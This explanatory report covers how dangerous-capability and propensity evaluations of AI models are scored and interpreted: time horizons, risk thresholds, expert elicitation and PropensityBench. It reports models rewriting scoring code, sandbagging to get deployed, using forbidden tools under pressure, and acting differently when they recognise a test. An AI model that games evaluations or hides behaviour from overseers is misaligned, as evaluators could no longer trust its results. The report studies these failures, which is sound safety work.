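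A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even when it averages 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could help only on the tasks with mixed results, so at best it would raise the success rate from about half to about two-thirds. To predict what a persistent attacker could do, we would need this breakdown as well as the horizon.

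### How much the time horizon depends on the analysis

In its March note, METR changes the assumptions behind the calculation one at a time. In one test, it altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which stretched it towards longer tasks. Removing them nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. A developer that reported only the 50% horizon would have shown a decline.

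Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that a handful of tasks happened to suit the model. Having seen the tasks in training could also explain the drop, but Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the most influential ones. The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of METR's estimate of the true time, and correcting for this noise might lower the model's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%.

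METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The uncertainty was larger for Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a developer had set a threshold at eight hours, this result could not have shown whether the model was above or below it.

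The curve also assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimated this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the curve they compared it with.

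The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. A forecast of when horizons will be ten times longer may therefore be better supported than a claim that today's model has a horizon below a certain number of hours. METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too, but this has not been tested.

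The trend depends on the computing budget. AISI calculates its own time horizons for hacking at 80% reliability, normally with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. When AISI raised the cap to 50 million, the horizon of the best models went from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the previous year became about 60% steeper. That change would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. This lowers the measured horizons of newer models the most, because they can do more of these tasks.

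### When the tasks run out

AISI knows that its usual cap understates what models can do. It keeps the cap partly to compare models over time, and partly because without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. To find the point where a model succeeds 80% of the time, evaluators need tasks on which it sometimes fails. Only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the cap.

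METR had the same problem. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

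Longer tasks extend the scale but make it harder to calibrate, because paying several experts to spend a week on each one is expensive. Most of the longer tasks in METR's earlier set already relied on estimates instead of timed attempts.

A one-week horizon also applies only to work similar to the tests. METR found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Using a time horizon in a risk claim therefore assumes that the dangerous activity consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers. Much of hacking fits this description, but deciding what a research team should work on next does not.

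### What the final answer leaves out

All these metrics usually start from a record of whether each attempt passed or failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should also examine the logs, which record what the model received, did and submitted. The paper collects cases in which the final result was misleading. Some models had found the solutions to hacking exercises on blogs or rewritten the scoring code to report success, so their scores were too high. Others had failed because they refused a task or a tool was broken, and these failures were scored as a lack of ability. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) similarly describes cheating in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. METR now has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a time horizon.

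Kirgis and colleagues show that log analysis can reveal errors in a benchmark, using one in which models act as airline customer-service agents. The usual score is the share of tasks that a model completes in all of several attempts, here five. The researchers used AI judges to look for faulty tasks in the logs of 13 models, then checked each one by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions or a reference answer that broke the airline's policy. Removing those tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

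These averages imply that models scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which fits the explanation that those tasks were close to impossible. But Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost every model failed, and removing the hardest half of any test would raise the average. The result therefore depends on whether they correctly separated broken tasks from merely hard ones in their manual checks.

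They then examined the conversations in which a simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them on the score alone would have missed this. The comparison uses 13 tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

Even when a claim is about misuse, evaluators need to know whether a model's method would work outside the test. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital cares only about the result, and a model that finds a bug in the scoring code has shown some skill at finding bugs. But a model that solves a hacking exercise by finding the password on a blog probably couldn't break into a hospital the same way. If the claim is about the model's own tendencies, the method can matter more than the result. A coding model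 that fails because of a typo gets the same score as one that fails after doing serious damage by deleting a whole branch of the project.

Another objection is that evaluators need AI judges to read long logs, and the judges can be wrong too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that people can check a sample. Their reply seems right for mistakes and open cheating, but it is less reassuring about a model that hides its intentions, because its logs might look normal.

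### When several metrics help

Every metric leaves something out, because nobody can make a decision by reading a million pages of logs, so simplifying is not in itself a reason to reject a score. Evaluators can often avoid relying on a single simplification by reporting several numbers, which works well when the numbers differ in something the threat model specifies. For example, McFadyen and colleagues recommend showing performance across a range of computing budgets. Readers concerned about people with few resources can then look at the low end, and those concerned about well-funded groups can look at the high end.

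With the extra numbers, a developer still has to choose which one to base the release decision on. Model A, from the invented hacking example, would score 15% with one attempt and about 80% with ten, and a developer that wanted to release it could emphasise the 15%. Choosing that number before the test, and justifying the choice with the threat model, would prevent this.

Using several metrics also gives little protection against a fault they share. The broken airline tasks would lower a model's score whether the rule was "succeeds at least once" or "succeeds every time". METR's 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent check on the 50% figure. A test on an undefended network can't show how a model would do against a defended one, however many budgets and attempts the evaluators try.

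Testing at large budgets also gets expensive when there are many tasks and each needs several attempts. AISI is trying to predict these results from cheaper runs. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that is still informative, by checking whether increasing the budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. If the success rate is still rising when the evaluators stop, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and a score below the threshold can't by itself justify a rule-out.

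## Expert judgement and where thresholds come from

More testing can show what score a model gets, but not whether that score is dangerous, which depends on how much harm would follow from it and how much harm is acceptable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification. Other researchers have tried to be more systematic by asking experts how much harm each score implies.

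### Acceptable harm, capability and test score

"Threshold" can mean an amount of harm, a described capability or a test score. US aviation rules use an amount of harm. Failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must happen less than once per billion flight hours (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). OpenAI's "High" level for hacking is a described capability, and the 50% in the invented hacking example is a test score.

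AI developers rarely say how much harm they would accept. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on defining this, and all scored below 25%. Laws in California and New York are more specific, defining a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. This definition sets the size of the harm but not an acceptable probability.

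An AI developer needs a threat model to translate an amount of harm into a model capability. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software developers who decide to attack the power plant or similar site where they work. They already know the site and how to program, so a model with those abilities would add little. The suggested threshold is the ability to write code that spreads through the network from inside without standard security software detecting it. For an outsider, help finding a way in could matter just as much.

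### Current thresholds for hacking

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the main companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. This wording dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

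Google's September 2025 wording refers to "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described a worrying cyberattack capability but said that the exact threshold was not yet clear. The February 2026 version dropped the category and has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic still runs the tests.

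OpenAI's threshold is about what a model can do, while Google's is about how much harm it would add. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's, for example if it automated attacks very well but few criminals had access to it. Their formula for harm includes a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for a public online service, lower for a service restricted to trusted customers, and possibly above 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify. A developer could cross a harm threshold just by publishing a model's weights, with no change in its test scores.

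Google doesn't give a number for "severe scale", and choosing one is difficult. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion. A 1% increase would be $5 billion of the first figure and $166 million of the second, so a threshold in dollars depends heavily on which losses are counted.

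### Four ways to choose a score

Developers often compare the score with something familiar instead of estimating harm. Each comparison still assumes something about the attacker and about what currently prevents attacks.

| When the developer would worry | Assumption about the attacker | Assumption about what limits harm now |
|---|---|---|
| The model matches human experts | Has no expert to ask, and can use the model's answers | Expertise is scarce |
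| People do several times better with the model | Resembles the people in the trial | The skill in the trial is the main obstacle |
| The model passes a fixed share of tasks | Needs roughly the mix of abilities in the test | The tasks cover the hard parts of an attack |
| The model is more helpful than an existing one | Can already use the existing model | Whatever kept harm from the existing model low will continue to work |

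The result of a comparison with experts depends on which experts the developer chooses. Cybench ranks its 40 capture-the-flag tasks by how long the fastest human team took, so a model that matches that team is well ahead of an average one. But a model could be far below any expert and still help a novice. Experts do seem to think the comparison matters. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

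Expressing uplift as a multiple leaves out the starting success rate. Going from 1% to 5% and going from 10% to 50% are both fivefold improvements, but the first adds 4 successes per hundred attempts and the second adds 40. Harm may also rise more slowly than skill. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters to imagine that AI raised novices' success at laboratory tasks from 5% to 25%. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, presumably because a novice would still face other obstacles.

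The meaning of a fixed pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are. In late 2025, the best results that SaferAI, an AI risk management research group, used for its estimates were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws. With a 50% threshold, the Cybench result would have been above it and the BountyBench result far below. A pass rate also treats tasks as interchangeable. A model that can do nine of an attack's ten necessary steps scores 90% but can't complete the attack alone. It might be less dangerous than a model that scores 10% because the only step it can do is the one that usually stops criminals.

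Testers who compare a model with an existing one don't have to say how much danger is acceptable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. They used either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, without knowing which. Because few people took part and one result was an extreme outlier, the report concludes only that neither model offers novices material help. Comparing two models can show which helps more, but to show that neither helps much, testers also need an outside standard, such as the results of people working without AI.

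Repeated comparisons can also let risk build up. If each new model is 10% more dangerous than the last and every developer considers a 10% increase acceptable, the tenth new model will be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original.

### Asking experts what a score means

SaferAI has tried to connect benchmark scores directly to harm. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) considered a criminal group attacking a large company. They told cybersecurity experts that, without AI, the group had a 25% chance of successfully creating and deploying malware. The experts then estimated the chance if the group had a model that could solve Cybench tasks up to a certain difficulty. They did this for five tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each task,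 the experts had 7.5 minutes to read and answer, 5 to discuss, and 2.5 to revise.

The researchers invited 20 experts and got complete, usable answers from five. For the easiest task, all seven usable answers were between 25.5% and 30%. For the hardest, the five answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. Their average is 58%, but no expert gave an answer within 10 points of that.

The experts worked in two groups, and the three high answers all came from one group. That group thought many criminals had limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. The other group thought real malware development involved many messy, connected problems that a practice exercise leaves out. One of its members wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the task was to how closely it resembled a real network. Some of the agreement within each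 group may have come from such discussion.

If nothing else about the attack changed, an increase from 25% to 38% would mean about 50% more harm, and an increase from 25% to 70% would mean 180% more. If the threshold allowed a model to at most double the harm, one group would approve the model and the other would reject it.

### One ransomware estimate

In a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the harm from whole attacks. They built nine scenarios and, for each, estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success, assuming that AI gave attackers no significant help. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve progressively harder benchmark tasks. Finally, they ran simulations that repeatedly drew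 values from the estimated ranges to get a range for the total harm.

One scenario involves gangs of about ten people who break into smaller companies, copy their data, encrypt it and demand a ransom. Without AI, the researchers' best estimates give:

10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million damage = about $102 million a year

To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers first assumed that 700 groups and individuals carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others, and that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size. They estimated that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. This leaves about 9 gangs, which they rounded to 10, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. Varying only this number within its range changes the estimated annual harm from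 about $10 million to $410 million.

The same equation can convert an acceptable amount of harm into a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator would accept an extra $50 million a year in damage from these attacks. If the number of gangs, their attempts and the damage per success stayed the same, the success rate could rise from 6.4% to about 9.5%. A model would reach the capability threshold if it raised the gangs' success rate to that level. To turn this into a score threshold, someone still has to judge which benchmark tasks a model with that effect would solve.

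The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for this judgement, and nine took part. Each gave about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discussed them with the others, and then revised them. This took so much work that the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts.

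In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. The researchers think the simulated experts may systematically underestimate total risk, which would affect the eight scenarios with no human estimates.

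Some links between tests and harm were also weak. No benchmark task measured ransom negotiation, so the researchers used Cybench instead, partly because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well a gang could encrypt the victim's data.

### How well experts predict

Most of these estimates can't be checked, but Parry and colleagues could check one kind of expert prediction. Before the results of a laboratory trial with novices were known, they asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) what share of the novices would complete three core tasks, with and without AI.

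| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even though they knew the most about laboratory work. This was a single trial with small groups, so it doesn't show that virologists are generally worse forecasters. But it is a reason not to set a threshold by asking a few specialists how much a model would help.

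Learning the result had little effect on most people's estimates of the larger risk. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. In the original survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That range became much narrower after people saw the result and each other's forecasts, perhaps because they had learned something or because they were following the group. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a capability would help with a particular step of a cyberattack.

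### False precision

A figure like $102 million comes from a series of guesses, though it looks like a measurement. A reader may remember the number but forget the range. The SaferAI researchers recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions.

The method can also produce changes in estimated harm that have little to do with AI. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that current AI reduced total harm. The simulated experts said that AI tools might hinder attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average, so estimated harm could fall even if the most likely value stayed the same. The method may also underestimate risk where rare, extreme attacks cause much of the damage.

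The researchers' main defence is that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. A company that calls a model's uplift "insufficient" has also judged how many people would attack and how often they would succeed, but outsiders can't see those judgements.

Readers can find an error in the ransomware estimate because the researchers gave numbers instead of calling attacks "fairly frequent". One of the figures behind the 200 attempts per gang came from the number of successful attacks per person. The researchers assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed, which gave 350 attempts. But they later used a success rate of 6.4%, which would give about 550, above the top of their plausible range. The error may not matter much, because they gave more weight to a different estimate.

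The SaferAI researchers also argue that numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicted ten times more damage and nothing changed, that would be a reason to review the model. Smaller errors would be harder to notice, because cybercrime varies a lot from year to year. In one survey they cite, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million between 2024 and 2025. A drop like that could hide a doubling in the number of successful attacks.

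The defence seems right that describing risk in words doesn't avoid the guesswork. But if the plausible range runs from $10 million to $410 million, a regulator can't use the estimate to determine whether harm is above a limit of $150 million. The estimate is more useful for finding which assumption matters most, or for deciding roughly where a capability threshold should go. Gekker and colleagues prefer capability thresholds for the decision itself, because experts looking at the test results should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed one.

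Even a rough number may be premature for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to them and decided that the evidence was too thin. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does convert capability results into expected deaths, and shows the author's estimates beside those of six subject experts and five superforecasters, but it also calls for better evidence. A developer that describes its biological weapons threshold in words has the same thin evidence, so leaving out the number doesn't make the threshold more reliable.

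### When a model passes the threshold

A developer whose model passes a threshold may decide that the threshold or the test was wrong and change it. Such a change can be reasonable or merely convenient, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. For example, if models with expert-level virology scores barely help novices in a laboratory trial, the old score threshold may have been too low for that threat.

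Gekker and colleagues recommend agreeing on thresholds while designing the tests. This makes it easier to spot when a threshold is later changed for convenience, but people can't foresee every problem with a test at that stage.

Keeping the three kinds of threshold separate would help outsiders judge a change to any of them. If a developer raises its score threshold but still accepts the same amount of harm, it is claiming that the old test overstated the danger, and should be able to show evidence. If it accepts more harm, it has changed its policy, and no test result can justify that by itself. Outsiders can't tell which has happened if the developer has never said how much harm it accepts. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that the lack of change logs made it hard to tell these changes from legitimate adaptation.

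OpenAI changed its release policy in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under the new framework, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The argument for this exception is that one more such model may add little harm when criminals can already use the rival's. But the total harm could be far above what OpenAI would have accepted before, and if several companies had the same exception, one company's release could loosen the rules for all of them.

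A developer can also change the test without changing the published threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests. OpenAI could therefore replace an easy test with a harder one, and a model that would have reached High on the old test might fall short on the new one, even though the definition of High stayed the same. To check for this, outsiders would need the results of both tests on the same model.

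## Experiments on test conditions: how models behave when the setting changes

Changing the test cases can change a propensity score as easily as a capability score. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 scenarios in which a model could open a password file against its instructions, and the model opens the file in 30 of them. The 3% is a share of the developer's scenarios, not of real uses, most of which involve no password file.

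To estimate the number of cases in real use from the 3% test result, we need to know how often real sessions contain the same incentive. If one session in 10,000 contains it, and the model behaves as it did in the test, the developer should expect 3 cases in a million sessions. If one session in ten contains it, the developer should expect 3,000. The developer could also halve the 3% rate by adding another 1,000 scenarios with no such incentive to the test.

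We therefore can't infer much about real use from the rate alone. Experiments that change one condition and keep the task the same are easier to interpret, because they show how much the rate depends on that condition.

### Pressure and tool names

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether twelve models use dangerous capabilities when given simulated access to them. Each scenario gives the model a task in an invented workplace and two tools that could each complete it. One tool is safe, and the other uses a dangerous capability that the model's instructions warn against. Both are proxies that return prepared messages and have no real-world effect. The 979 scenarios cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself or acquiring resources.

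The safe tool always returns an error. The model has up to 12 turns to deal with this, then up to 12 more after each of 12 messages that increase the pressure. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce computing resources, threats to the model's survival, offers of more power, and weaker oversight. The benchmark's label for the last is "evaluation awareness", but it consists of telling the model that fewer of its actions will be checked. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The senders also become more senior, from automated systems up to executives and board members.

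A run counts as a failure if the model calls the forbidden tool at any point.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

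Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash failed more than six times as often. For the last column, Sehwag and colleagues changed only the forbidden tool's name, for example from "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool did the same thing and the model got the same warning, but o4-mini's failure rate nearly quadrupled. Asking the models about the rules would not have revealed any of this, because in over 99% of cases they said they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool.

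Pressure may not explain the whole increase from 18.6% to 46.9%. A model under pressure also gets 12 more rounds in which to fail, while the safe tool keeps returning errors. A constant 3.5% chance of failing in each extra round would be enough to produce the same increase. Some models made over 90% of their forbidden calls immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages mattered. Replacing them with twelve neutral reminders would show how much of the increase they caused.

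The overall score also depends on the mix of scenarios. Under pressure, o4-mini failed in 4.3% of the biological scenarios and 31.3% of the hacking ones. Its overall score of 15.8% averages the four areas with equal weight. This is a reasonable choice, but it isn't based on how often people use the model in each area.

### The assumptions that PropensityBench states

Sehwag and colleagues list five assumptions about their test.

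| Stated assumption | How real use might differ |
|---|---|
| The description of each tool is accurate | A dangerous tool may have a vague or misleading description |
| The model can use the tools competently | A model may fail to cause harm because it makes mistakes |
| The model knows that both tools achieve the same result | It may doubt that the dangerous shortcut would work |
| The safe tool always fails, and the error is not the model's fault | The safe way usually works, so there is less temptation |
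| The model has an explicit warning about the harm | It may have no warning |

Because the list is explicit, a reader can work out whether each difference would raise or lower the failure rate. A safe tool that usually worked would probably make failures rarer, but a lack of warnings could make them more common, so we can't treat 46.9% as either an upper or a lower bound on the failure rate in real use. Researchers could also use the list to design further experiments, such as one in which the safe tool works half the time.

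All five assumptions are only about the test. A claim about real use would also need the assumption that models treat simulated tools as they would real ones. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that tests with real tools in an isolated environment would be more realistic. Even then, the model might recognise the environment as a test.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it may be in a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

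The highest recent figure is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the work, this was in one pre-release test, so the figure may not apply to other tests. The figure also measures how often the model considered the possibility, which is weaker than believing it.

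Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 uses a different measure. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

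Figures for the same model can differ widely depending on the measure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared three measures for OpenAI's GPT-5.2: tests for scheming (covertly breaking rules), tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score), and real ChatGPT conversations.

| Measure | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | Real conversations |
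|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the whole conversation and calls it a test | 99.99% | 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's written reasoning says its alignment is being evaluated | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0.018% |
| The model's written reasoning discusses how it is graded or overseen | 61.9% | 76.0% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly all of these tests when asked, but it usually did not mention that they might be alignment evaluations. The separate copy relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

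A model that used this ability to decide when to misbehave could behave well in almost every test and still misbehave in about 95% of real conversations. The figures show that GPT-5.2 had the ability, but not that it used the ability this way.

Written reasoning can also become less informative. Forkast reported in July 2026 that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found stated awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often. A developer that reported only the 16% figure would be assuming that the model recognised fewer tests.

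### Recognising a test and acting differently

A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it would anywhere else, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, cheema calls this evaluation sensitivity. Sensitivity matters more than awareness for a risk claim, but cheema found that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

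Suppose a model considers that it is in a test in 960 of 1,000 runs, and misbehaves in 10 of the 1,000. If all 10 are among the other 40 runs, the misbehaviour rate in that group is 25%, against 1% overall. If the model misbehaves in about 1% of the runs in each group, awareness seems to make little difference. Even if it never misbehaves in the 40 runs, the zero-failures bound for that group is about 7%, which is too high to support a claim that the behaviour is rare.

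Comparing the two groups is inconclusive because the runs may differ in other ways. For example, the most artificial scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise and the most tempting. Researchers can get better evidence by changing only what the model believes.

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described Apollo's finding that removing a model's awareness of a test increased its covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. Evaluators have most reason to fear this result because it means the model looks safer in a test than it would elsewhere.

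In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice tested two models on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

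Fable 5.2 also cheated in about 10% of runs on a wider set of such traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, it exploited the flaws, and it seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. It may therefore have cheated less on the traps mostly because it had become better at recognising them.

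OpenAI's results suggest the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what a test was for.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling them the test's correct purpose changed the success rate substantially, and telling them an incorrect purpose changed it substantially in the opposite direction. One possible explanation is that a model will push past a warning it would respect in real use if it thinks the test measures persistence.

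This might also explain peralice's result. The added line said that Fable 5.2 was in a test and that the test measured behaviour, and the second part is a strong hint not to cheat. An experiment with several versions of the line, some giving the test a different purpose, could separate the two effects.

A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what the test's designers want. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied "metagaming", or reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. A model might correctly conclude that a test is about alignment but assume the right answer is to follow every instruction, including dangerous ones.

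OpenAI tracked this reasoning through part of o3's training, before any safety training. The model's stated awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stage included no alignment scenarios. In one test, where the model could falsify its answers to a safety board, it reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misbehaviour did not change significantly overall.

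Later training had different effects in different tests. In a test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its other reasons. In another test, the model found out that a high score would keep it from being deployed. Metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in that test, and misbehaviour, meaning deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. This matters for dangerous-capability evaluations because they can rule out a capability only if the model tries.

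Because test awareness can shift scores in either direction, an evaluator can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every score. The evaluator needs to measure the effect for each model and each kind of test. Those measurements would also strengthen Anthropic's argument about misalignment, whose stated limitations include unnoticed test recognition.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a case in which a model attacked real people during a test. In replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model reasons this way.

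### Tests built from real conversations

Building a test from real use can make it harder for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. They search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and use an AI grader to count the known kinds. The share of replies with a given problem is their forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is public, they run the same grader on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

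GPT-5.2 classified the simulated and real conversations as tests at similar rates, 5.12% and 5.38%. It discussed grading or oversight in its reasoning for 0.076% of the simulated conversations and 0.12% of the real ones.

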